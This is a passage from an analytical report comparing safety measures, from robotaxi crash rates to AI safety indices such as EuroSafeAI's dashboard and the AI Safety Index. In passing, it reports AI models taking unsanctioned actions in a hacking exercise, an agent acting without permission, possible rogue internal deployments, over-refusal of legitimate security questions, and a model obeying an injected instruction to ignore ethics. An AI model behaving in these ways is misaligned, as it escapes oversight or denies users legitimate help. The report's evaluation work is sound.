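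- *City.* Of the first eight crashes of Tesla's Cybercab, four happened under human supervision in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. The other four were driverless, in Austin.
- *Road type.* Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. The mileage totals available for Tesla don't separate freeways from city streets, and one Cybercab crashed at 53 mph.
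- *Severity.* The eight Cybercab crashes include hitting a pothole at 5 mph. Towing doesn't separate serious crashes from trivial ones either, because operators tow cars that are undamaged but can't resume driving. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 in which the other party did.
- *Withheld details.* Companies can ask NHTSA to keep their descriptions of crashes confidential. Tesla did so until 2026, when newly released descriptions revealed two of the remote-driving crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

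Companies can also set their own severity threshold in public statements. In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). By Motorhead's count, Tesla's driverless cars had six reportable crashes in May and June alone. Both statements could be true if Tesla considered none of the six "notable", a term the federal order does not define.

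### Tesla and Waymo in numbers

Despite those obstacles, a rough comparison is possible. Motorhead reports that Tesla had 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles up to September 2026, and identifies one as an injury crash. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* puts Waymo at one crash every 98,000 miles over 127 million miles, or about 1,296 crashes. Waymo's own injury figures cover 271.3 million miles.

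| | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Rate per million (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, all reported | 24 | 2 | 12 (7.7 to 17.9) |
| Waymo, all reported | about 1,296 | 127 | 10.2 (9.7 to 10.8) |
| Tesla, injury | 1 | 2 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) |
| Waymo, injury | 183 | 271.3 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) |

Tesla looks slightly worse than Waymo on all crashes and slightly better on injury crashes, but neither difference is good evidence about which company is safer. If Tesla's true rate for all crashes were the same as Waymo's, it would still have 24 or more crashes about a quarter of the time. For injury crashes, Tesla's interval runs from far below Waymo's rate to four times that rate.

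One changed report could reverse the companies' ranking on injury rate. Dagens says Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash as property damage only, then changed it in December to a minor injury with hospitalisation. A similar change to one of the 24 driverless crashes would double Tesla's injury rate to 1.0 per million miles, above Waymo's. Tesla would need about 18 million driverless miles, nine times what it had, for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting an injury rate twice Waymo's.

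The comparison of all crashes is also unfair to Waymo. Until June 2025, companies had to report even minor damage. Most of Waymo's 127 million miles came before then, while all of Tesla's driverless crashes came after. On the other hand, three of Tesla's remote-driving crashes happened after it started driverless service in January. If all three are among the 24 and the builder removes them, Tesla's rate falls to 10.5, almost the same as Waymo's.

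Mileage also explains most of the recent rise in Tesla's driverless crashes, if the two mileage totals measure the same thing. Motorhead emphasises that these crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. On that assumption, Tesla drove about 380,000 driverless miles up to July and about 1.6 million afterwards, so its crash rate fell from at least 16 per million miles to at most about 11.

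Jang's method needs no mileage data. It treats how often a car is hit from behind as a sign of how much it is on the road, and compares that with how often the car rear-ends another vehicle. Among human drivers in rear-end crashes, the two happen equally often. In the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars, the automated car hit the other vehicle about 0.12 times for each time it was hit. This ratio could be misleading if driverless cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly. Without Waymo, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0 to 0.45, so the remaining operators have too few crashes to rank against one another.

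### California's disengagement reports

Before driverless services were common, people compared companies by how often a human had to take over. From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report every year their miles driven and "disengagements". A disengagement occurred when the technology failed or the test driver had to take control immediately for safety.

Companies had to judge for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. Google, whose project became Waymo, replayed takeovers in simulation and did not report those it considered unnecessary. A company that reported every cautious takeover would look worse than one that applied a stricter test. Companies also chose their own routes, so a company could improve its average by driving a few hundred miles on quiet suburban roads instead of in downtown San Francisco.

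News outlets ranked the companies anyway, usually by miles per disengagement. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came ahead of both leading American programmes:

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 110 | about 13,200 |
| Cruise | 831,000 | 68 | about 12,200 |

Baidu's lead was based on six disengagements. The 95% interval for its rate runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, which includes the figures for both Waymo and Cruise. Those two companies publicly criticised the measure in early 2020. They had an interest in doing so, but they were right that it was a poor measure of safety. Ranking companies by disengagements also gives them a reason to tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which could make testing more dangerous.

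In 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the annual reports with reports on more specific events, such as system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. The state also requires companies testing on public roads to report any crash that causes injury or property damage, however small. That threshold is lower than the federal one, so anyone building a composite score would need to match the records before adding California's crash reports to the federal count.

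A rate of incidents per mile is meaningful only if the incidents happened during the miles counted. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents involving self-driving cars by 23.4 million autonomous miles in California to get 1.67 incidents per million miles. The miles come only from California, but the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses and software faults. The paper urges caution about comparing that rate with human crash rates.

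### Conditions for a comparable rate

Driverless cars meet several conditions for comparing companies that chatbots and general-purpose models don't. The federal order defines a reportable crash in the same way for every operator and penalises companies that don't report. A mile is a much more uniform unit of exposure than a conversation. Police reports and insurance claims record many of the same crashes independently of the company. Human drivers use the same roads, which gives each operator a local benchmark. Chatbots lack a comparable benchmark because nobody has an equally good record of what happens when people in crisis talk to a friend instead.

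Operators are still not required to publish their miles. To compare two operators, someone building a composite score needs each one's miles by city and road type, split into supervised, driverless and remotely driven, with empty miles shown separately. The operators would also have to label driverless trips the same way and publish their crash descriptions. None of this would require new technology, since an operator can already log where each car goes and whether anyone is inside.

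More disclosure wouldn't immediately solve the problem of small fleets. With 2 million miles, even perfect records could reveal only very large differences in injury rates. Crashes that cause death or serious injury are rarer still, and Waymo had only three in 271.3 million miles.

NHTSA's current reporting order lasts three years from April 2025, so it will expire in April 2028 unless the agency renews it. IIHS already considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

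## Three indices built from tests of models

Crash rates are hard to compare across driverless-car operators because the operators choose their own roads and drive very different distances. Someone testing AI models can give them all the same questions, so exposure is equal. The resulting capability-risk score estimates how dangerous a model could be, but it is only loosely linked to actual harm. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts produced in February 2026, warns that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

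Three current indices differ in how they treat a model's general or hazardous capabilities. An American index excludes them from the risk score, a Chinese one includes them, and a European one lets readers choose how much weight to give them.

### Six tests and a plain average

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced the American index, called the Risk Index, in late 2025. It averages six tests:

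- *Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set*: how useful the model's answers are to someone asking biology questions that could serve either research or a weapon.
- *Agent Red Teaming*: how well the model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its safeguards.
- *Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration*: how far the model's stated confidence exceeds its accuracy on difficult academic questions.
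- *MASK*: how easily pressure gets the model to give deliberately false answers.
- *Machiavelli*: whether the model plans, exploits or deceives in text-based scenarios.
- *TextQuests Harm*: how likely the model is to take intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games.

The average runs from 0 to 100, and lower scores indicate safer models. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came ninth, even though it led the centre's separate rankings for text and vision ability.

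A plain average lets a low score on one test fully offset a high score on another. For example, suppose two hypothetical models both score 30 on four of the tests, but one scores 90 on virology and 10 on overconfidence, and the other scores the reverse. Both average 36.7, but anyone worried about biological weapons would much prefer the second model, while a hospital that relies on a model's stated confidence would prefer the first.

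Overconfidence can also fall just because a model answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model's stated confidence averages 90% and it gets 30% of the questions right, a gap of 60 points. Its successor has the same average confidence but gets 60% right, which halves the gap. If the miscalibration score equals that gap, the composite falls by 5 points. The virology test has the opposite weakness, because a model without virology knowledge helps an attacker as little as one that refuses to answer.

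Averaging the two tests makes sense in a summary of how far people can trust a model's behaviour, but not in a measure of catastrophic risk. Avoiding overconfidence in exam answers doesn't offset helping someone with a pathogen. The choice of tests also affects how much weight each kind of behaviour gets. Machiavelli and TextQuests Harm are both set in fiction, so a third of the score depends on how a model behaves in stories and games.

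### Capability and safety in one score

The Chinese index belongs to the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which gives each model two scores in each of four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The capability score comes from testing the model on tasks such as exploiting software flaws or troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The safety score comes from testing its safeguards and honesty, including whether it refuses dangerous requests. The Risk Index for each area combines the two scores. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers.

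An illustrative rule shows what combining the scores can do:

risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

A model that scores 40 for capability and 60 for safety has a risk score of 16. If its successor scores 80 for capability and still scores 60 for safety, the risk score doubles to 32. The first report found this pattern among reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. They scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

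The result depends on the rule for combining the scores, as four more invented models show. The last column uses the average of capability and (100 − safety) instead of the product.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Risk by product | Risk by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 80 | 70 | 24 | 55 |
| L | 60 | 50 | 30 | 55 |
| M | 50 | 60 | 20 | 45 |
| N | 30 | 10 | 27 | 60 |

The riskiest model is L if the scores are multiplied, N if they are averaged, and K if only capability counts. M cannot be the riskiest under any rule in which risk rises with capability and falls with safety, because L is both more capable and less safe than M.

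K, L and N form what the platform calls the Risk Pareto Frontier, the set of models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. This frontier contains the most worrying models, whereas Pareto frontiers usually contain the best available options. This method is useful because it doesn't require weighting the two scores, but it includes N for having the weakest safeguards, even though N may not be capable enough to help an attacker with anything.

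The first report also tracked the highest Risk Index that any model had reached. Over a year this record rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The record can never fall and a single release can set it, so it's less useful for comparing developers than the trends for individual model families. The GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four areas, while Grok's loss-of-control risk rose sharply. DeepSeek's cyberattack, biological and chemical risks rose and then fell.

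These figures are now old. Concordia AI, which runs the platform, lists a report for the first quarter of 2026 in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, with a headline about safeguards against misuse improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, and an August update carried a headline about a "severalfold" rise in risk indices. If version 2.0 changed the tests or the formula, part of that rise comes from the revision. Comparing two developers is safest when both scores come from the same version.

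### How the Systemic Risk Index works

EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index, from September 2026, covers four risks named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. According to *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, it draws 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and tests 18 models on them in three stages:

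1. The model answers each item as published. These answers don't count towards the score, because the model may have seen the item in training.
2. The model faces four alterations of the item: a paraphrase, a switch between formal and casual language, a reframing (such as asking for a list of steps), and a follow-up that asks it to reconsider its answer.
3. The model receives the request inside a simulated deployment, with a system prompt, invented documents and a conversation history.

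Another language model, Hermes-4-70B, writes the paraphrases, the changes of tone and the simulated deployments. EuroSafeAI chose it partly because it rarely refuses.

In one example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused a plain request to create AI that spreads propaganda against feminist movements. In the simulated deployment, Maverick outlined a plan when the request came from a supposed government consultant who attached a meeting transcript. But the system prompt also included an instruction to work "without external compliance or ethical constraints", even though EuroSafeAI had instructed Hermes not to add rules of conduct. The original request had no such instruction, so the scenario partly tested whether Maverick would obey an instruction to ignore ethics.

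The dashboard gives each developer a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The table shows the scores under the dashboard's stricter setting, called worst case. The last column, which doesn't count towards the overall score, shows how well the models did at answering legitimate security questions instead of refusing them.

| Developer | Models tested | Overall score | Legitimate questions |
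|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.5 | 54.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-oss-120b | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, Grok 4.3 | 59.6 | 76.9 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | GLM 5.2, GLM 5 | 59.3 | 75.8 |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 76.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.7 Flash | 48.3 | 85.0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9 | 88.8 |
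| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.6 | 90.6 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5, Mistral Small 4 | 17.9 | 98.8 |

The overall scores match an unweighted average of the four risk categories, and each category's score matches an unweighted average of its graded benchmarks. The dashboard has 11 graded benchmarks for harmful manipulation and one for loss of control. The loss of control benchmark therefore has a quarter of the weight in the overall score, 11 times as much as any manipulation benchmark.

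The loss-of-control benchmark consists of forced-choice questions about whether the model wants power, resources or survival. A model's answers to these questions are weak evidence of how it would behave as an agent. Anthropic has the best score on the benchmark, 75.4, but its model Mythos 5, which the index doesn't cover, took unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs in AISI's hacking exercise.

Averaging within a category can also hide large differences. The weapons category contains HarmBench, which includes direct requests for chemical or biological harm, and SOSBench, whose requests are specific enough for the answers to be operationally useful. On HarmBench, the top five developers all score between 94 and 98. On SOSBench, Anthropic scores 77.0, OpenAI 68.6, xAI 35.4, Z.ai 30.3 and Google 24.6. Google has the best result of the five on HarmBench and the worst on SOSBench, and its category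 average is 60.9.

The order of developers is still fairly stable. Anthropic leads all four categories and Mistral comes last in all four, so changing the category weights can't move either of them. Dropping one category at a time reverses only two pairs: Z.ai passes xAI if either weapons or cyber offence is dropped, and DeepSeek passes Meta if cyber offence is dropped.

### Mean and worst case

The dashboard can score a model by its mean result on the altered prompts and the simulated deployment, or by its worst result on each item.

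Suppose two models answer ten items in five versions each, and every answer scores 0 or 100. The first model fails all five versions of two items and passes everything else. The second fails one version of every item. Both models average 80 across all versions, but if each item is scored by its worst version, the first model still averages 80 and the second averages 0.

The gap between the two settings therefore indicates whether a model's failures cluster on a few items or are spread over many. Scores for the 18 models fall by 14.8 to 36.6 points in the worst case. The table shows six of these models.

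| Model | Published wording | Altered prompts | Simulated deployment | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.4 | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 49.3 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

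Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B are level on mean score, but Llama's worst-case score is more than 14 points lower. Llama's failures seem to be spread over more items, so a user who rephrases a refused request is more likely to get an answer from it.

Gemma and Llama tie on EuroSafeAI's mean because it gives the one simulated deployment as much weight as the four altered prompts together. If all five counted equally, Gemma would score 76.1 and Llama 72.5.

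Using the worst case instead of the mean produces large falls in score but has little effect on how the models rank. Of the 153 pairs among the 18 models, only five change order. Two of the five involve Llama 3.1 8B, and the other three are between models whose scores were already close.

Simulated deployments change the scores more than rewording the prompts does. Qwen 3.7 Flash scores slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the published wording, but in simulated deployments Qwen's score drops to 64.3 and Sol's rises to 88.1. Rewording moves each model's average by less than four points in either direction, so the models' scores on the public items don't seem to depend much on having memorised the exact words.

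Scoring a model by the worst of five answers suits tests of what a determined attacker could get, since an attacker can keep trying and needs only one usable answer. It's less suitable for the manipulation tests that ask a model to rate political leaders or respond to authoritarian statements, because an ordinary user gets one answer, which usually won't be the worst of five.

The worst-case score also depends on how many versions the testers try. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each version would score 77 with five versions and 60 with ten. EuroSafeAI's grades are therefore absolute only if the number and difficulty of the altered versions stay fixed.

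Grading errors also affect the worst-case score more than the mean. If the grader wrongly fails 3% of safe answers at random, a perfectly safe model would score 97 on the mean but only 86 in the worst case, because it has five chances to fail each item.

### The cost of refusing

EuroSafeAI leaves three tests on the dashboard ungraded because they don't measure the risk in question. One is the test of legitimate security questions, where a model fails by refusing. The developers' ranking on this test is almost the reverse of their overall ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Anthropic is first overall but last on this test, and Mistral is the opposite.

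This makes a high overall score harder to interpret. Some of it may come from general caution instead of skill at recognising dangerous requests. A model that refused every request would look perfectly safe on cyber offence, which is why EuroSafeAI doesn't treat the result on legitimate questions as a safety score. Someone choosing a model for a security team would benefit from reading the two columns together, because a cautious model will refuse many of the team's questions about attacks.

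The developers rank in a different order again on the ungraded test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in a tool's output). Mistral scores 86.0, ahead of Alibaba at 63.0 and Meta at 31.5. A buyer worried mainly about hijacked agents would learn more from this row than from the overall score.

The remaining diagnostic, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons. The Chinese platform uses it as evidence of capability. EuroSafeAI shows the result but measures capability differently.

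### Should capability raise a risk score?

EuroSafeAI's dashboard has a slider for the weight *w* in its capability formula, *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*. The capability score *c* is the model's result on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general ability. Take an illustrative strong model X with good safeguards and a weak model Y with poor ones:

| Model | Safety *s* | Capability *c* | Score at *w* = 0 | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 1 |
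|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73 | 58 | 73 | 55.4 | 42 |
| Y | 34 | 10 | 34 | 55.3 | 90 |

At *w* = 0.5, the score is the square root of *s* × (100 − *c*). This is √(73 × 42) for X and √(34 × 90) for Y, both about 55. The composite rates the two models as equally safe because Y's lack of ability almost exactly offsets its poor safeguards, even though X usually refuses and Y usually tries to help but can't do much.

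The argument for counting capability is that safeguards alone are a poor measure of what an attacker could accomplish. A weak model that complies with a request to help design a weapon may provide nothing beyond what is in a textbook, while a strong model that refuses almost every such request could still do serious damage the one time someone gets around its safeguards. If someone steals a model, or downloads it and removes its safeguards, only its capabilities remain. A regulator deciding which models to inspect most closely therefore has good reason to start with the most capable.

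The argument against counting capability in the score is that a developer would lose points for making a better product. Under EuroSafeAI's formula at *w* = 0.5, X would need 1.8 more points of safety to offset one more point of capability, while Y would need only 0.4. A developer could also improve its score by submitting weaker models for testing, without making anyone safer.

Subtracting capability also causes some double counting. CySecBench, one of the cyber benchmarks, grades answers on a scale from refusal to complete working code, so a model that tries to write an attack but fails can get a better safety score than one that succeeds. The subtraction then gives the weaker model credit for the same weakness again. AgentHarm avoids this because it measures only whether the model agrees to do the task.

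General ability is also a poor measure of hazardous ability. A model could be excellent at programming but know very little virology, especially if its developer kept dangerous biology out of the training data. EuroSafeAI applies one general measure to weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation. The Chinese platform's capability tests are better suited to measuring hazardous ability because they cover each risk area separately.

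The form of the equation matters as much as the choice of measure. Under the illustrative product rule, X has a risk of 15.7 and Y has a risk of 6.6, but under EuroSafeAI's rule at equal weight, they tie. The product rule assigns zero risk to a model with no capability, however bad its safeguards are, while EuroSafeAI's rule gives such a model the worst possible score if its safety score is 0, for any *w* below 1. Neither rule comes from data on actual harm.

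The slider helps by making this choice visible. A comparison of developers would be clearer still if it showed safety and capability in two columns. Readers could then combine them for a particular purpose if they wanted to, and everyone else could see that X and Y have the same composite score but almost nothing else in common.

### Which models stand for a developer

EuroSafeAI scores developers by testing particular models. Anthropic's score comes from Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, not from any Opus or Mythos model. Meta's comes from two Llama models instead of its newer Muse line. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model that few people would choose to represent Meta's current work. Alibaba's score comes from a single model.

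Among the models that EuroSafeAI did test, the choice of which one represents a developer makes little difference to the developer's score. The largest gap between two models from the same developer is 4.3 points, for Mistral, while the developers' overall scores span 56 points. OpenAI would stay ahead of Google whichever of their tested models represented them. The choice could reverse the order of xAI and Z.ai, whose models' scores overlap, or of Meta and DeepSeek.

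Meta's position on the mean depends much more on which model is used. Llama 3.1 8B scores 72.4, level with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash, but Llama 4 Maverick scores 60.7, below DeepSeek V4 Flash. An index that used just one of these Llama models could place Meta beside Google or near the bottom.

The models left out could differ by more than this. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its testing incidents, Mythos 5 was much more willing than Opus 5 to take a severely harmful action. A score based on Sonnet and Haiku can't show whether the company's next release will behave more like Mythos 5 or Opus 5.

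Some models are never released to the public. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. Indices built from public models don't cover this risk, and a developer could score well on its public models while running much less reliable ones internally.

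Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. Axios reported Mistral's complaint that the Future of Life Institute's index penalises these models, since the businesses that deploy them can add their own safety controls. The same complaint would apply to EuroSafeAI's tests, which don't include any controls that a bank or hospital adds to a Mistral model.

Mistral has a point about well-run deployments, but anyone who can add controls to an open model can also remove them. Openness doesn't explain Mistral's low score, since OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b is also an open-weight model and scores 65.9 in the worst case, compared with 20.5 for Mistral Medium 3.5. The test measures how much protection each model has as released. Anyone who downloads the model can change that protection, so a developer's score should be read as applying to the unmodified model.

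### Checking the grades and the altered prompts

EuroSafeAI grades responses using a benchmark's fixed answer or rule where there is one. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, independently grade the rest. To check the models' grades, two people graded a random sample of responses without seeing them. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement.

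| Graders | Kappa | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.82 | 95 |
| GPT and people | 0.78 | 95 |
| Claude and people | 0.79 | 83 |
| GPT and Claude | 0.83 | 12,039 |

The automated graders therefore agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Agreement is weaker on harmful manipulation, where the kappa is 0.66 between GPT and the human graders and 0.79 among the human graders. Claude also refused to grade 12 of the sampled responses, including 10 of the 15 on weapons, so the human check of its grading in that category covers only five responses.

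Both graders come from companies that the index ranks, and those companies finish first and second. This doesn't show that the graders are biased, and a sample of 95 responses from 18 models is too small to tell. Researchers could test for bias by having people grade several hundred responses from each developer's models, then checking whether GPT is more lenient than those people towards OpenAI's models, and whether Claude is more lenient towards Anthropic's.

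The alterations needed checking too, because a paraphrase that changes the request no longer tests the same thing. One person compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% preserved the underlying harm. With that sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 75% to 90%. The results varied by category:

- loss of control: 96%
- cyber offence: 92%
- weapons: 79%
- harmful manipulation: 67%

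Alterations that fail to preserve the harm affect the worst-case score more than the mean. Hermes wrote three alterations of each item, and each had roughly an 81% to 88% chance of preserving the harm. If these errors are independent, about 42% of items have at least one version that tests something else. If a paraphrase makes a harmful request harmless, a reasonable answer could count as a failure, and the worst-case setting would keep that score. Every model gets the same altered items, so this probably distorts the ranking less than the grades.

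### What readers understood

EuroSafeAI also asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. The table shows how many agreed (answered 4 or 5).

| Statement | Agreed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I can tell whether the dashboard shows the mean or the worst case | 17 |
| I understand how changing the capability weight affects the ranking | 16 |
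| I can tell missing measurements from poor performance | 12 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score isn't enough to call an organisation safe | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

Nearly everyone felt able to read the score, but fewer than half felt they understood its limits. The dashboard explains each benchmark and links to its source, so poor documentation probably doesn't fully explain this gap. Putting a letter grade beside a company's name encourages readers to treat the grade as a judgment of the company.

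The study was small, and the researchers recruited whoever was convenient, so among other readers the share who feel they understand the limits could easily be a quarter or two-thirds. It also recorded only what people believed they understood, so some of the 20 who felt sure of what the score represents may have been wrong. A better test would ask questions with right answers, such as whether Anthropic's B+ means its models have caused fewer injuries than Google's (it does not) or whether the grade covers Mythos 5 (it does not).

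## The AI Safety Index: expert grades, and whether indices agree

EuroSafeAI calculates its letter grades from tests of models. The AI Safety Index also gives letter grades, but experts assign them after reading a file of evidence on each company. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, benchmarks, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The staff sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

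Seven reviewers then graded the companies, each covering only the domains that matched their expertise. The institute converts each letter to points (4.0 for an A, 3.3 for a B+, 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averages the six domains. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic's overall score was

(3.18 + 2.43 + 2.65 + 1.22 + 2.82 + 3.74) / 6 = 2.67

A score earns a letter grade only if it reaches that grade's value, which is 2.3 for a C+. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December to 2.28 in July, so its grade fell from C+ to C. The July report's scorecard shows the C, but its text still lists a C+.

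The domains count equally, although Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten. If reviewers weight the indicators within a domain equally, each one in Existential Safety makes up 4.2% of the overall score and each one in Information Sharing 1.7%. Two of the Information Sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence. With equal weighting, each could raise a company's overall score by up to 0.07 points. Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which didn't.

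### What discretion allows and what confidentiality hides

The institute sets no weights within a domain, so reviewers can take context into account. For example, after one of Alibaba's AI agents acted without permission, reviewers gave the company credit for dealing with the problem properly, whereas an incident count would only have added one to the company's total. Reviewers also receive a summary of Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments where the state already sets expectations.

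Discretion also means that an indicator can matter for one company and not for another. The July edition added an indicator for military use of AI. Six of the nine companies pursue defence work, but the Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause development had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B-. There may be good reasons for both results, but readers can't see how much weight reviewers gave each fact.

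The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the reviewers disagree. An average of 2.0 could come from three reviewers who agree that a company is mediocre and each give it a C, or from three who disagree and give it an A, a C and an F.

Probably only three reviewers graded Current Harms in December, the fewest the institute allowed. Every letter grade is worth a number of points ending in .0, .3 or .7, so the average of three grades, rounded to two decimals, always ends in 0, 3 or 7, as all eight scores in that domain do. If one of three reviewers raises a company's grade in one domain by a full letter, its overall score rises by 0.056, about the gap between fourth and fifth place in December.

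Averaging expert ratings can hide a lot of disagreement, as research on a different task shows. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses in a mental health setting. About 27% of the variation in individual ratings reflected real differences between the responses, compared with about 52% when the three experts' ratings were averaged. The experts disagreed systematically because they worked from different clinical frameworks, and they disagreed most on the highest-stakes items.

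AI companies probably differ from one another more than those responses did, so the safety panel may well agree more. But it includes both machine-learning researchers and governance specialists, and they may disagree on principle. In July, some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Averaging the grades doesn't settle whether missing evidence should count against a company.

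Reviewers could instead discuss their disagreements. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators. When scorers disagreed, all the authors discussed the case until they agreed on a score, and they wrote more specific criteria as they went. Outsiders can apply those criteria themselves, which they can't do with a reviewer's private weights. But a consensus score hides the original disagreement unless someone publishes the first round of scores.

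### How incidents enter the grades

In December the Current Harms domain had seven indicators: four sets of benchmarks, and one each for watermarking, user privacy and protection against fine-tuning that removes safeguards. None covered incidents, but in the institute's own announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) attributed a considerable drop in Current Harms scores largely to "recent horrific incidents involving ChatGPT". OpenAI scored 1.77 in the domain, below Google DeepMind's 2.10, although OpenAI scored higher overall.

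Nobody outside the panel can tell how many points OpenAI lost because of the incidents. The same edition replaced two robustness tests with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a change that could also have lowered scores. ChatGPT incidents can't explain why other companies scored poorly. In the full December report, the Future of Life Institute emphasises weak benchmark results and privacy, and says Anthropic lost marks for starting to train on users' conversations by default.

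The July edition added an indicator for serious incidents and how companies respond to them. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material and "nudified" people, including minors. For OpenAI they mentioned the Adam Raine case, and for Google DeepMind, lawsuits over Character.AI, a chatbot from another company. For Meta, one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding on children's safety as well as incidents with its companion chatbots.

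A database editor would have to decide whether Google counts as the developer or deployer of Character.AI, and whether the Meta finding concerns an AI system. A reviewer can give such cases partial weight, which is often fairer than counting them fully or not at all. But readers can't check whether reviewers held every company equally responsible for its partners and platforms.

OpenAI's grade in this domain rose from C- to C, even though incidents now had a separate indicator. The July grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face or Anthropic's testing incidents, which became public after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

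### Places four to eight

In December, the companies in fourth to eighth place scored between 1.17 and 0.98, a gap of 0.19 points on a scale of more than four points. The Future of Life Institute published that edition's domain scores to two decimals, so anyone can check how much each domain affects the ranking. This table shows each company's place when one domain is left out and the other five count equally.

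| Domain left out | xAI | Z.ai | Meta | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Risk Assessment | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Current Harms | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7= | 7= |
| Safety Frameworks | 5= | 4 | 8 | 5= | 7 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Information Sharing | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Meta could rank anywhere from fourth to last. It had published a safety framework but had the lowest score for information sharing, so its rank depends on how much weight each carries. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stay first, second and third whichever domain is left out.

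By July, xAI had fallen to seventh and Meta had risen to fourth.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | 1 → 1 |
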